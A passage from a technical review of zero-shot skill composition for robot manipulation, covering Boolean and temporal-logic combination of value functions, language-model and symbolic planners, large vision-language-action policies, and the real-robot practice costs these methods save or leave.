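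| All tasks share the same goals, and ending at any of them ends the attempt | Needs an agreed set of end states, which is awkward when a block can come to rest anywhere |
| Every goal earns one of two rewards | Holds for success and failure, but not if some placements are better than others |

The last assumption is necessary for a full Boolean algebra, but the three operations give correct values without it.

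Uncertain results cause the most serious problem. Suppose a robot can place a block carefully in either of two bins, with a penalty of 0.5, or toss it, with a penalty of 0.125 and an equal chance of landing in each bin. A block in a wanted bin earns a reward of 1. If only the left bin counts, careful placement is worth 0.5 and the toss 0.375. If either bin counts, careful placement is still worth 0.5, but the toss is worth 0.875. A robot that combines the values for "left" and "right" by taking the larger one still values the toss at only 0.375, so it places the block carefully.

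The example is a two-goal case of a proof by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, who constructed problems in which every possible set of wanted goals has a different best action. With ten goals, there are 1,023 best actions, so no small collection of stored value functions can cover them all.

The method often does better than this worst case. In the four-room grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues randomly sent moves in the wrong direction, added dense rewards and let tasks end at different goals, and the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found the same at low rates of slipping, but with frequent slips both the original method and their own fell well short of optimal.

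The original method handled "not" particularly poorly, because computing it means adding and subtracting three estimates, each with its own errors. In one test, a grid with 16 goals, half of all moves slipped and a wanted goal was worth 2 points. The original method scored 0.5 points below the newer one when 20–40% of the terms in a task contained "not", and 1.3 points below when 60–80% did. In the video game the two methods did equally well, perhaps because only one of the five test tasks used "not".

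### Adding order and prohibitions

Boolean logic can describe the desired end state but not what should happen first or what must never happen. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2024) adds both with linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always", "next" and "until".

The main example is a robot that must go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. Its existing skills for reaching buttons and cylinders may cross blue regions on the way, and reordering them won't help. The robot therefore trains with an extra entry in its state that records whether it has entered a blue region since the current skill began. It learns to treat "at a button" and "at a button after crossing blue" as different goals.

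1. A program translates the formula into a small diagram of stages. In the first stage, the robot has yet to reach a button. In the second, it has yet to reach the cylinder.
2. A planner works on this diagram, which has only a few stages, to find which event moves the task towards success and which events would make it fail.
3. For each stage, the system writes a Boolean expression. For the first, this is "at a button, not in a blue region, and without having crossed one".
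4. The system combines the stored value functions to get a policy for that expression. When the robot reaches the button, the diagram moves to the next stage and a new combination takes over.

The designer has to choose the possible prohibitions before training. With ten events and a prohibition for each, 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of events and broken prohibitions could count as goals, although many may never occur.

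Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a grid representing an office. The robot learned 11 basic skills in 100,000 steps and combined them for four tasks, such as delivering coffee without breaking any decorations. With no further learning, it did nearly as well as methods that had trained on the tasks for up to 400,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning, a value-learning algorithm, never learned the longest task, which was to deliver mail and coffee and then patrol four rooms.

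In a video game with image input, the combined policies were close to optimal on average. They sometimes failed on the tasks with the hardest conditions because small weaknesses in the skills added up. The third test used a simulated point robot that moved continuously across a plane. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show its paths for six tasks but give no success rates.

### When the robot must learn more

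Skill Machines guarantee that the robot will satisfy the formula if its skills are accurate, the results of its actions are certain, and every event that could move the task to another stage is achievable from every state. The route may be inefficient, because the robot does the best it can in each stage without considering the next.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested two tasks that break the last condition. In one, the robot had to fetch coffee and take it to the office, but one of the two coffee machines was a trap it could not leave. When the robot started close to the trap, it went there and failed. In the other, it had to reach the office, but not before getting coffee. Having coffee and being in the office at the same moment would complete the task in a single stage, so the planner chose that as its goal. No square of the grid contained both coffee and the office, so the robot failed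 every time.

With further practice, the robot learned the best policy in both cases. While exploring, it chose the action that scored highest under either the combined skill or a new value function for the task, so it started with the combined skill's abilities and improved from there. Because this requires further practice, it is no longer zero-shot composition.

A robot arm would often face the same problem. A block that has fallen off the table can't go into any zone, and a broken glass stays broken. Because the robot optimises each stage separately, it may also leave a block too crooked for the next block to rest on.

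### What the formulas can express

Weighted sums and logic can express different tasks. A weighted sum can reward a blue block three times as much as an orange one, which Boolean logic can't do when every goal is either wanted or not. But a weighted sum can't give a reward only when both blocks are in place if each of its two features covers a single block. With weights of 0.5, the robot would get half the reward for placing one block. A designer could add a third feature for "both in place", but only before the robot learns its successor features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the performance guarantees to tasks that the features can't express exactly, so old skills may still give the robot a useful start.

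The logical methods also need a reliable test for every event in the formula. If a sensor fails to detect contact with the glass, the robot can break a rule against touching it even if every calculation is correct.

These methods have been tested much less on contact-rich manipulation than in mazes and games. Earlier researchers applied a related idea to robotic manipulation in 2018, approximating "and" by averaging the two tasks' rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that averaging also gives some reward to states that satisfy only one of the conditions. The exact methods avoid that error, but their proofs assume that actions have fully predictable results, and results are least predictable when a robot handles objects.

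## Language models and symbolic planners that choose the skills

To combine value functions with a formula, someone has to state the new task as weights or logic, but people usually give instructions in words, often for tasks that the robot's designers never considered. Premise 4 holds for such a task if the library's skills can carry it out and there is a way to check the result. The composer still has to choose which skills to call, either by searching over facts about the world or by using what a language model has learned from text about everyday tasks.

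### Facts and names

A symbolic planner works with predicates, which are true-or-false facts such as "door open". Each skill is described by its precondition, which lists the facts that must be true before the skill can run, and by the facts it changes. Suppose a closed door stops a robot from pushing a T-shaped block and an L-shaped block into place. The skill "open door" makes "door open" true. "Push T" and "push L" both need an open door, and each makes it true that its block is in place. If the goal is only to have the T in place, the planner starts from the current facts, tries the skills whose preconditions hold, and finds the plan "open door, push T".

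This search is fast because ten predicates allow at most 1,024 combinations of facts. The goal is also a list of facts, so the same predicates can be used to check the result. But the planner ignores everything the predicates leave out, so it may treat a barely open door the same as one that is wide open.

A language model can choose among skills given only their names and a description of what they do. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes two systems from 2022 that show the main ways to use one. The first, SayCan, multiplies the language model's rating of each learned skill by an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed, and picks the skill with the highest product. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the model rates "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "go to the sink" at 0.3. If the sponge is out of reach, picking it up might have a 10% chance of success and going to the sink a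 90% chance. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sink. A value function learned from a reward given only for success can supply the estimates, because it approximates the chance that a skill will succeed.

In Code as Policies, the language model writes a program that processes what the robot perceives and calls functions that control the robot. Unlike AlphaNPI's programs, these programs can contain loops and conditions, such as "for every block on the table, if it is blue, put it in the box".

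### Predicates learned together with movements

A planner needs the truth value of each predicate, which a real robot has to work out from camera images. Many systems train one network to move the robot and another to recognise which predicates are true. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to do both for each skill. They call the result Predicate-Action Skills, or PACTS.

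A PACTS skill uses the current observation to generate a short sequence of movements and, for every step, a number between 0 and 1 for each predicate. A predicate counts as true if its number is above 0.5. The skill generates the movements and numbers together by gradually refining random noise, so the predicted facts match the movement the robot is about to make. A standard planner proposes a sequence of skills, and the robot runs the first one until the predicates indicate that it has had its effect. The planner then plans again from the updated facts.

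Quartey and colleagues first compared PACTS with other networks on a two-dimensional simulated task with a T-shaped block, an L-shaped block and a barrier that opens at the press of a button. A single policy learned the whole task, without a planner. PACTS earned the highest average reward with all four network designs, though they ran each policy only seven times. It predicted the predicates with 92–94% accuracy, compared with 75–84% for a separate predictor. On two more realistic simulated kitchen tasks, the separate networks earned more reward with three of the four designs, and neither approach was consistently better at predicting predicates.

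Quartey and colleagues then split the demonstrations into skills and gave the planner goals that no demonstration had shown on their own. In the block task, they asked the robot to move only the T and closed the barrier while it was pushing the T. The system detected the change, reopened the barrier and finished the task. On a real robot, every demonstration showed four coloured cubes being packed, but the planner could recombine the skills to pack only the red and yellow ones.

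These are weak tests of premise 4. Each new goal is part of a task that people had demonstrated in full, and Quartey and colleagues give no success rates for the recombined goals. They also wrote the planning rules by hand and chose the predicates, which are the facts the robot learned to recognise. The training labels came from the simulator or, for the real robot, from people who marked when each fact changed in the recordings.

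### A library of repairs

ASPIRE, which builds a library by writing and debugging programs, starts with a fixed set of functions that engineers wrote for perception, planning and control. A language model writes a program that calls these functions, and the system runs it in a simulator. The system records the inputs, outputs, errors and images for each call so the model can find and repair the step that failed. If another copy of the model can reproduce the success, the system adds the repair to the library.

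The repairs that *ASPIRE* calls skills are mostly notes. Each describes a type of failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with sample code. The hand-written functions are closer to atomic skills.

To test whether the notes help with unseen tasks, the researchers built libraries from different numbers of short source tasks. They then tested the model on ten long tasks, such as putting two items in a basket, changing either the positions of the objects or the task itself (for example, asking for a bottle in the drawer instead of a bowl). For each task, the model wrote one program without trying it out, and the system ran that program on 50 arrangements of the scene.

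| Source tasks in the library | Objects moved | Task altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 25 | 6% | 22% |
| 50 | 14% | 29% |
| 90 | 23% | 38% |

Without a library, ASPIRE did about as well as an earlier programming agent, so most of the gain came from the stored repairs. The averages were smooth, but results on individual tasks were erratic. With the full library, three of the ten tasks with moved objects had success rates of 100%, 94% and 32%, and the other seven scored 0%. On an altered task with soup and tomato sauce, success went from 78% with no library to 68%, 2% and then 70% as the library grew. Each task had only one program per library, so its score depended heavily on whether that program happened to be sound. The 50 runs measured the reliability of that one program, so they don't show how consistently the model could write a reliable one.

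The zero-shot test used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models would probably do better. With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE reached 97.9% on the same set of long tasks, but only after running and repairing a program for each task in the simulator. This is impressive automatic programming, but that practice means it isn't zero-shot composition.

### One new skill for every task

*Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARE, a system that divides the work into three layers. In the top layer, a language model interprets the instruction once, at the start. The middle layer is a sequence of skills, such as "approach", "track", "pick" and "place". These skills use a bottom layer of general abilities, such as locating objects and planning collision-free movements.

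The language model only fills in a form with the type of action ("pick and place" or "pick, pour and return"), the objects, their number and the destination, or outputs a question if the instruction is ambiguous. Ordinary software turns the completed form into a sequence of skills. This prevents the model from specifying impossible movements, but it also limits how far an instruction can depart from what the engineers expected.

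A real six-joint arm attempted each of four kinds of task 30 times.

| Task | Skill added for it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sort soft and hard objects into boxes | None; this was the starting library | 279 of 300 objects |
| Pour water into a cup | Pour | 24 of 30 trials |
| Insert a plug | Insert under camera guidance | 25 of 30 trials |
| Flip a package | Flip | 23 of 30 trials |

Each sorting trial had ten objects, and the robot sorted all ten correctly in 16 of 30 trials (53%). That is close to the 48% expected if each object independently had a 7% chance of failure, so reusing reliable skills does not prevent errors from adding up.

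Ren and colleagues report that reuse cuts deployment time by 40–80%, but they did not measure this. They assign sorting a set-up time of 100% and the next three tasks 60%, 40% and 20%, and describe these numbers as "illustrative". The experiments showed that "approach" worked in all four tasks and "pick" in three. But every task after sorting needed a new hand-made skill, so the researchers did not test whether the existing library was enough for a new task.

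### How far these systems are from learning by reward

None of the three systems learned its atomic skills from a success-only reward.

| System | Source of the atomic skills | Role of success signals |
|---|---|---|
| PACTS | Demonstrations cut into short pieces | Predicates tell the planner when a skill has finished |
| ASPIRE | Functions written by engineers | Success tests tell the language model whether a repair works |
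| SHARE | Controllers written by engineers | Completion tests tell the robot when to start the next skill |

ASPIRE comes closest to learning skills from sparse rewards, because it learns from its own attempts and keeps what succeeds. But it changes programs and notes instead of a policy, and it gets much more feedback than a 1 or a 0. For example, the record of an attempt can show that the robot found the object but could not reach it. SHARE trains only its perception, using labelled images and 52 recorded grasps that teach it to tell soft objects from hard ones.

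These systems therefore provide evidence about premise 4 but almost none about premise 1. However, neither interface requires demonstrations or hand-written skills. AlphaNPI-X's postconditions are already predicates, so a symbolic planner could use them to pursue combinations that its seven higher-level skills don't cover. Unlike AlphaNPI-X's composer, such a planner would not need to train on each new goal, but stacking would still be unreliable.

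### One large policy instead of a library

Many robotics researchers doubt that a separate skill library is necessary. They train one large policy on demonstrations of many tasks to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such vision-language-action models usually start from a network trained on images and text from the web. Researchers don't have to divide behaviour into skills, name them or write their preconditions. The policy can also learn movements that fall between two named skills, such as shifting its grip on a cup before pouring.

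Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *π0.7*, a model with about five billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues trained it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, videos of people, web data and recordings of earlier policies at work, including failures. Some of those policies had learned partly by reinforcement learning. Labels for the speed and quality of each attempt let the model learn from poor attempts without imitating them when asked for good ones.

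π0.7 could do several short tasks for which the researchers had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth. It also folded shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 81% of the time by remote control. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of the robot data, performance on new short tasks dropped much more than when they removed a random 20%. This supports the idea that such a policy learns to combine skills from the variety of its training data.

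Robots still needed help with longer tasks. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its own model, reports that a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person guided it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train a second policy that gave them automatically, and it roughly matched the human coach.

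This result supports both views. One network replaced a library of separately trained skills, and teaching it a new long task required no new demonstrations of movement. But it still needed a composer, first the coach and later the second policy, to divide the task into short steps and request them in order.

Other recent systems combine the two approaches. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a vision-language model can supply the target for each call to a general-purpose policy. Google DeepMind develops both kinds of model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented a model in July whose strengths include "tool orchestration" for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's most capable vision-language-action model in November.

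### Familiar skills in unfamiliar combinations

If large policies learn reusable skills, they should be able to combine them in new ways. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *MESA*. They fine-tuned existing models on about 7,000 demonstrations for one arm and about 7,000 for a pair of arms, then tested the models on familiar tasks and on new combinations of familiar steps. Every scene included other objects so that the policy had to follow the instruction. They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a general language model that had no training on the tasks and moved the two arms by calling functions.

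| Model | One arm, familiar | One arm, new combination | Two arms, familiar | Two arms, new combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.8% | 46.7% | 68.7% | 37.5% |
| π0-FAST | 46.5% | 28.9% | 53.7% | 28.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 25.0% | 15.0% | 47.0% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 41.2% | 34.7% |

The trained policies learned something they could recombine, but success rates for the three in the table were between a quarter and just over half lower on new combinations than on familiar tasks. Some of the new combinations are longer, so part of the drop may be because they are harder. GPT-6.1 Sol is a rough check on this, because all the tasks were equally new to it. Its success rate fell by about 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for π0.5 with two arms, so most of π0.5's drop was probably because the combinations were unfamiliar.

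GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well as π0.5 on the new combinations, and with ten runs per task the difference could be due to chance. It did much better with unfamiliar kinds of object, succeeding 52% of the time, against 19% for π0.5 and 26% for the best trained policy. Its weakness was movement, and even on the familiar set it succeeded in 64% of pick-and-place runs but only 27% of handovers between arms and 13% of tasks with moving parts such as doors. A language model that calls reliable skills for these movements could plausibly outperform both.

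Wilcox and colleagues also counted how often a policy completed the wrong task. When π0.5 completed a task on the single-arm combinations, it was the requested one 82% of the time. Given its overall success rate, this means the robot did the wrong task in about 11% of all runs and completed no task in about 43%. Misunderstanding the instruction was therefore a smaller problem than failing to complete any task.

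Large policies have scored much lower in other tests. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), policies trained on 300 tasks succeeded on only 0.7–4.4% of attempts at unseen multi-step tasks. *RoboLab* (2026) found low success overall and concluded that current policies lack the planning needed for longer tasks. *Decompose and Recompose* (Zhang, Wu and Han, 2026) reports results on a set of unseen tasks for OpenVLA, a widely used policy from 2024. OpenVLA succeeded 57% of the time on a laptop task but less than 2% of the time on six of the 13 tasks at the first difficulty level.

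These results don't settle what the newest models can do, because Wilcox and colleagues tested π0.5, not π0.7, which was much better at following a coach through new tasks. Still, there is a general reason to request one step at a time. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) separates several causes of failure, including unfamiliar combinations of instructions and familiar instructions that require different movements in new situations. A policy that handles each stage separately avoids the unfamiliar combinations, but it can still fail because of the new situations, the problem premise 2 describes.

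### A sensible plan that fails

A plan can make sense in words but be physically impossible. In one of ASPIRE's simulated tasks, a robot had to drive to a radio on a table and pick it up. It recognised the radio, but its program chose a stopping place within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the collision-avoidance software rejected. The language model found the error in the record of the failed attempt and changed the program to try other angles. A composer that knew only that the attempt had failed might have attributed the failure to the camera or the grasp.

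Symbolic plans can fail in the same way. A plan may include a grasp that is valid according to its symbolic facts but that the arm can't reach. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) points out that a new sequence can also start a skill from an unfamiliar state, and the predicates may be the same for familiar and unfamiliar states. Running each skill in a simulator first, as MOSAIC does, would catch many of these failures but take more computing.

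When a skill is missing, the options depend on how much the composer can do with the lower-level functions. In SHARE, an engineer has to add the skill. ASPIRE can sometimes construct a substitute. In one simulated task, the robot had to put an upright book under a shelf that was too low for a hand holding the book upright. Claude Opus 4.6's program lifted the book above the cabinet, got stuck and never succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of the test scenes. Both models had the same functions and could practise, but only Opus 5.5 found this behaviour. Neither could have added a sense of touch or a new kind of motor control, because ASPIRE limits its programs to the functions that people provide.

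Finally, the robot may be wrong about the current facts. If the system reads a packed cube as still on the table, the robot wastes time trying to pack it again. If it reads an unpacked cube as packed, the planner leaves that cube out and may end the task early. These errors compound, as skill failures do. A system that reads each fact correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, gets ten facts all right only about 82% of the time.

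Quartey and colleagues warn that their predicates can be wrong when something blocks the camera's view or when different situations look alike. The planner also relies on facts that a skill predicts for the next step, before the robot has observed the result. New observations correct these predictions as the skill continues, but a wrong prediction can end the skill early. Replanning helps only if a later image shows the mistake. In SHARE, when a skill reports a failure, the robot stops and reports the cause instead of replanning.

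## What zero-shot composition saves on a real robot

The last of the five premises is that what a robot learned still works on the machine that performs the task. If it doesn't, composition can't save a physical robot any practice. How much it saves also depends on what "zero-shot" means, because researchers use the term for three different things.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

AlphaNPI-X's composer trained on all seven higher-level tasks inside the outcome model, without practising any of them in the environment. Pierrot and colleagues then tested it on those tasks with new arrangements of blocks.

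Other systems don't train on the new task. They search, calculate or write a program, which takes computing time but no practice time on a physical robot.

In work on sim-to-real transfer, "zero-shot" usually means that a policy trained in simulation is used on a physical robot without further training. The policy may already have been trained on the same task in simulation, as OmniReset's was for peg insertion.

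| What the robot skips | What may still happen beforehand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practising the task in the environment | Training on that task inside a learned model | AlphaNPI-X |
| Any training on the task | Searching, calculating or writing a program | CompPlan, MOSAIC, the Boolean task algebra, ASPIRE's test of unseen tasks |
| Practising on the physical robot | Practising the same task in a simulator | OmniReset, SPIN |

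When a physical robot succeeds at a task it practised in simulation, this shows that the simulator was good enough, but not that the robot can combine skills for a task it has never practised anywhere.

### What the robot still has to practise

A robot that learns and combines skills interacts with its environment for four purposes, and composition removes only one of them.

| Purpose | Effect of composition |
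|---|---|
| Learning the skills | None, but many tasks can share the cost |
| Learning the outcome model | Adds this cost, unless a simulator or stored values replace the model |
| Practising the new task | Removes it |
| Carrying out the task | None |

AlphaNPI-X used 750,000 episodes of 50 steps each, 37.5 million steps in total, all to train the skills and the outcome model. At 25 steps a second, that would take 417 hours, or a little over 17 days without a pause.

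The saving on new tasks is still large. The composer trained for 700 rounds of at least 20 episodes, simulating 100 futures before each decision. If an episode took three decisions and each future needed just one two-second skill, trying all of those futures with an arm would have taken about 97 days. The outcome model made this unnecessary, and collecting its data took 28 hours of movement.

Reuse also spreads the practice time for the library over more tasks. With seven tasks, 17 days of practice comes to about two and a half days per task. With 70 tasks, it would be about six hours per task, if the same 20 atomic skills were enough for all of them.

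On a physical robot, however, setting up the blocks might take more work than moving the arm. About 515,000 of AlphaNPI-X's episodes began with a fresh arrangement of the blocks. At ten seconds per arrangement, a person would need another 60 days of non-stop work to set them up. The simulator arranged the blocks instantly, and 28 copies of the arm shared the skill practice, so training the skills took two days.

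### The price of practice on real robots

Researchers have run practice on this scale with physical robots, mostly for grasping. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes about 800,000 grasp attempts by 6 to 14 robots over two months. In *QT-Opt* (2018), Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues used seven robots to collect 580,000 attempts. This took about 800 robot hours for one skill, nearly twice AlphaNPI-X's total. That is less than five days per robot, but the data came from several experiments over four months.

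Robots can easily practice grasping unattended. In the 2016 experiment, random movements already succeeded 10–30% of the time, so the robots easily achieved their first success. A robot can also drop an object back into its bin and try again without anyone resetting the scene. Kalashnikov and colleagues left their robots running at night and on weekends. Stacking is harder to practice this way because random movements almost never build a stack, and someone may have to retrieve a block from the floor.

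Kalashnikov and colleagues came close to learning from success alone. Their robots received a reward of 1 for holding an object above a certain height at the end of an attempt, with a small penalty for each step. The robots detected success themselves by comparing camera images after dropping the object. But unguided movement in their larger space of actions would rarely have worked, so they started with a hand-written policy that succeeded 15–30% of the time. The final policy grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

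Longer tasks take far more robot time. *Deep RL at Scale* (2023) reports on a fleet of 23 robots that learned to sort rubbish and recycling in three office buildings. Collecting the training data took 9,527 robot hours over 24 months, even with a head start from simulation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) notes that simulation can cut the time needed to collect real grasping data from a few months to a few days.

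By 2026, practice on real robots had become much faster for policies that start from demonstrations. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 two-armed robots four hours of practice on eight tasks, such as brewing tea and restocking shelves. The robots shared one policy and received a reward of 1 only if an attempt succeeded.

| Campaign | Robots | Amount of practice | Starting point |
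|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* | 6–14 | 800,000 grasps | Random movements |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 7 | About 800 hours | Hand-written policy |
| *Deep RL at Scale* | 23 | 9,527 hours | Training in simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | About 60 hours | Policy trained on demonstrations and earlier attempts |

Wang and colleagues' policy averaged 0.91 on the four long tasks after the four hours of practice, compared with 0.79 before practice and 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Graders marked each stage of a task separately and gave half marks for a flawed stage or one that needed a retry, so these scores are not success rates. People also took over when a robot needed correcting.

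In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), people first teach the policy through demonstrations and interventions. In the last phase of training, they only mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The system takes the last few seconds before a failure, finds similar moments in successful attempts, and trains the policy more often on what the robots did in those moments. With 96 robots practising, success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The tests were 120 trials on two robots that had not taken part in training.

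With only eight robots, the same method made the policies for packing the phone and assembling a stool worse than they had been at the start. The 96 robots had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or about one every 35 hours per robot. At that rate, a single arm repeating AlphaNPI-X's practice would have about 12 faults.

These results weaken the practical case for composition wherever people can provide demonstrations. Eight tasks took 60 robot hours in total, while the skill library took 417 hours and builds a tower of four blocks only 31% of the time. Composition is more useful when no one can demonstrate the task, when there is only one robot, or when new tasks arrive faster than a fleet can practise them.

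### New combinations of familiar parts

CompoSuite, a set of 256 simulated manipulation tasks, tests whether policies can handle combinations they have not seen. Each task combines one of four robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacle settings (including no obstacle) and one of four objectives, such as pushing the object or placing it on a shelf.

In *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2024) trained policies on recordings of 224 of these tasks and tested them on the other 32. The recordings came from trained robots that succeeded about 90% of the time. Some policies used an ordinary neural network, and others used a modular one with a separate module for each arm, object, obstacle and objective. For each task, the modular network connects the four matching modules, which together determine every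 action. This differs from running one skill after another, so CompoSuite does not test whether one skill can start where another ends.

In a harder test, the policies learned from 56 tasks, only one of which used the KUKA arm, and then had to do that arm's other 63 tasks.

| Policy | New combinations after 224 tasks | New combinations with an arm seen in one task |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, ordinary network | 73% | 2% |
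| Value learning, ordinary network | 68% | 3% |
| Copying, modular network | 88% | 11% |
| Value learning, modular network | 86% | 18% |

With 224 tasks, a policy trains on each arm in about 56 of them, and the new combinations are the few left out of training. When it trains on an arm in only one task, it can't separate the movements specific to the arm from those specific to the task. The smaller number of training tasks may explain part of the drop, but the policies still did well on the tasks they had trained on. Modular networks helped in both tests but didn't solve the harder one.

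The training data matters as much as the network. When Hussing and colleagues kept expert recordings for 76 tasks and replaced those for the other 148 with recordings from robots that had barely begun to learn, success on new combinations fell to between 7% and 18%. Even the expert recordings provide little evidence about learning from sparse rewards, because the robots that made them received shaped rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting.

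In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) used only 14 of the 64 tasks for one arm. They trained a generative model to produce artificial records of single steps, including for combinations it had never seen, and then trained a separate policy for each new task on these records. If a policy did well enough when tested, they added its artificial data to the training set for the next round. After four rounds, average success on unseen tasks had risen by 22 percentage points to 55%.

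Training on the named task with invented data is zero-shot in the same sense that AlphaNPI-X is, but each round still needs test runs in the environment to decide which data to keep. The 55% is somewhat inflated because it counts the best result for each task. Pham and colleagues tested each policy ten times during training, with ten runs per test. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout, the best of its ten tests would average about 74%. The average still rose from round to round when they did not carry over the best earlier results, so the improvement is probably real.

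### When a skill almost fits

Sometimes the library has no skill for the new task but has one that comes close. *SRSA* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves such a skill and practises it further. The paper studies assembly, in which a robot arm inserts a plug into a matching socket. The library has one policy for each of 90 pairs of parts, and the robot has to learn ten new pairs.

1. A neural network predicts how often each old policy would succeed on the new pair. It compares the shapes of the parts, how they move in contact and which actions solve the task.
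2. The system tries the five most promising policies in simulation and keeps the best one.
3. The robot practises the new task in simulation, starting from that policy and giving extra weight to its own best attempts.

The network needs examples of contact and of useful actions, but nobody has solved the new task yet. Guo and colleagues get these examples by taking the parts apart, because pulling a plug out of a socket is much easier than putting it in.

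With a shaped reward, the new policies succeeded 82.6% of the time on average, compared with 69.4% for policies trained from scratch, and they reached any given success rate in less than half the training. With a sparse, success-only reward, their average success rate was 2.35 times that of training from scratch. This supports learning from sparse rewards once a good starting skill exists, but it doesn't show that the whole library could be learned that way, since the old policies had learned from shaped rewards and reversed disassembly paths.

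Retrieval reduces the training needed to learn a skill but doesn't eliminate it. One round of training takes 32,768 simulated steps, and the policies that Guo and colleagues tested on a real robot were trained for up to 500 rounds, or about 16 million steps. AlphaNPI-X used 37.5 million steps to train its entire library and outcome model.

On the real robot, the retrieved and retrained policies succeeded in 45 of 50 trials across five pairs of parts, compared with 27 of 50 for policies trained from scratch in the same number of rounds. Before the trials, a person guided the arm by hand to record where the plug should end up. Guo and colleagues note that this 90% success rate is below the 99% or more that factories require.

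### From the simulator to the robot

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the difference in how well one policy does in each:

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the expected discounted reward of policy π. The reality gap never closes completely, but the performance gap can be small if the policy is robust to the differences between simulation and reality. A policy can also do better on the real robot than in simulation. With camera images, OmniReset did much worse on the real arm than in simulation at the drawer task, but better at inserting the peg.

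In manipulation, contact is one of the main causes of the reality gap. Real materials deform when pressed, and objects can alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually simplify this, for example by treating contact as happening at a few points, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in reality. Friction and mass are hard to measure and can change as parts wear. Simulators also advance time in small steps, and the errors this causes can build up over long tasks.

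A policy can also learn to depend on a simulator's mistakes. If simulated fingers can hold a block by one corner and real fingers can't, training in the simulator does not push the policy toward a better grip. A planner that searches in the simulator can exploit the same mistakes, just as it can exploit errors in a learned model.

Aljalbout and colleagues list several remedies. Domain randomisation varies properties such as friction, mass and lighting during training, so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range covered in training. Real-to-sim transfer uses measurements from the robot to correct the simulator. Some systems train on simulated and real data together, and others use simpler states and actions that leave out details the simulator gets wrong. Skills can also leave out such details, since a planner that needs only the zone where a block will end up can ignore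 the exact path it takes.

Combining skills in sequence widens the performance gap between simulation and the real robot. Suppose every skill succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 85% on the real robot, and the skills fail independently. On the real robot, the success rate is ten percentage points lower for a single skill, but it falls from 81% to 52% for a sequence of four and from 60% to 20% for a sequence of ten.

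Even if a skill learned in simulation still works on the real robot, it may leave the block in a slightly different place than the outcome model predicts. One possible remedy is to keep the simulated skills and relearn only the outcome model from real attempts. For AlphaNPI-X, that would take 28 hours of movement instead of 17 days, plus the time to reset the blocks.

### Planning on a real arm

In 2018, a real robot arm was already combining skills from a simulator for tasks it had not practised. He, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-Shot Skill Composition and Simulation-to-Real Transfer by Learning Task Representations*, trained one policy in simulation to reach eight points in space. The policy takes a short list of numbers that selects a skill, and values between those of two skills produce intermediate movements. A composer then used the same simulator to plan while the real arm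 was working:

1. It set the simulator to the observed state of the real arm.
2. It drew 15 candidate skills and simulated each for four steps.
3. It ran the best one on the real arm for two steps, then started again.

The arm traced a rectangle in the air in about two minutes and a triangle in slightly less time. For the rectangle, the composer chose a skill 62 times, simulating 3,720 steps to select the 124 that the arm took. A second policy, which had learned to push a box in four directions, combined two pushes to move a real box around a corner.

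The system built by He and colleagues had no practice on the real arm and no training on the new shapes, so it meets the two strictest meanings of "zero-shot" together. Frequent observation also kept errors in the simulator from building up. But the tasks were easy by later standards. The rewards measured distance to the target, drawing in the air involves no contact, and a robot can push a box on a table again after a bad push.

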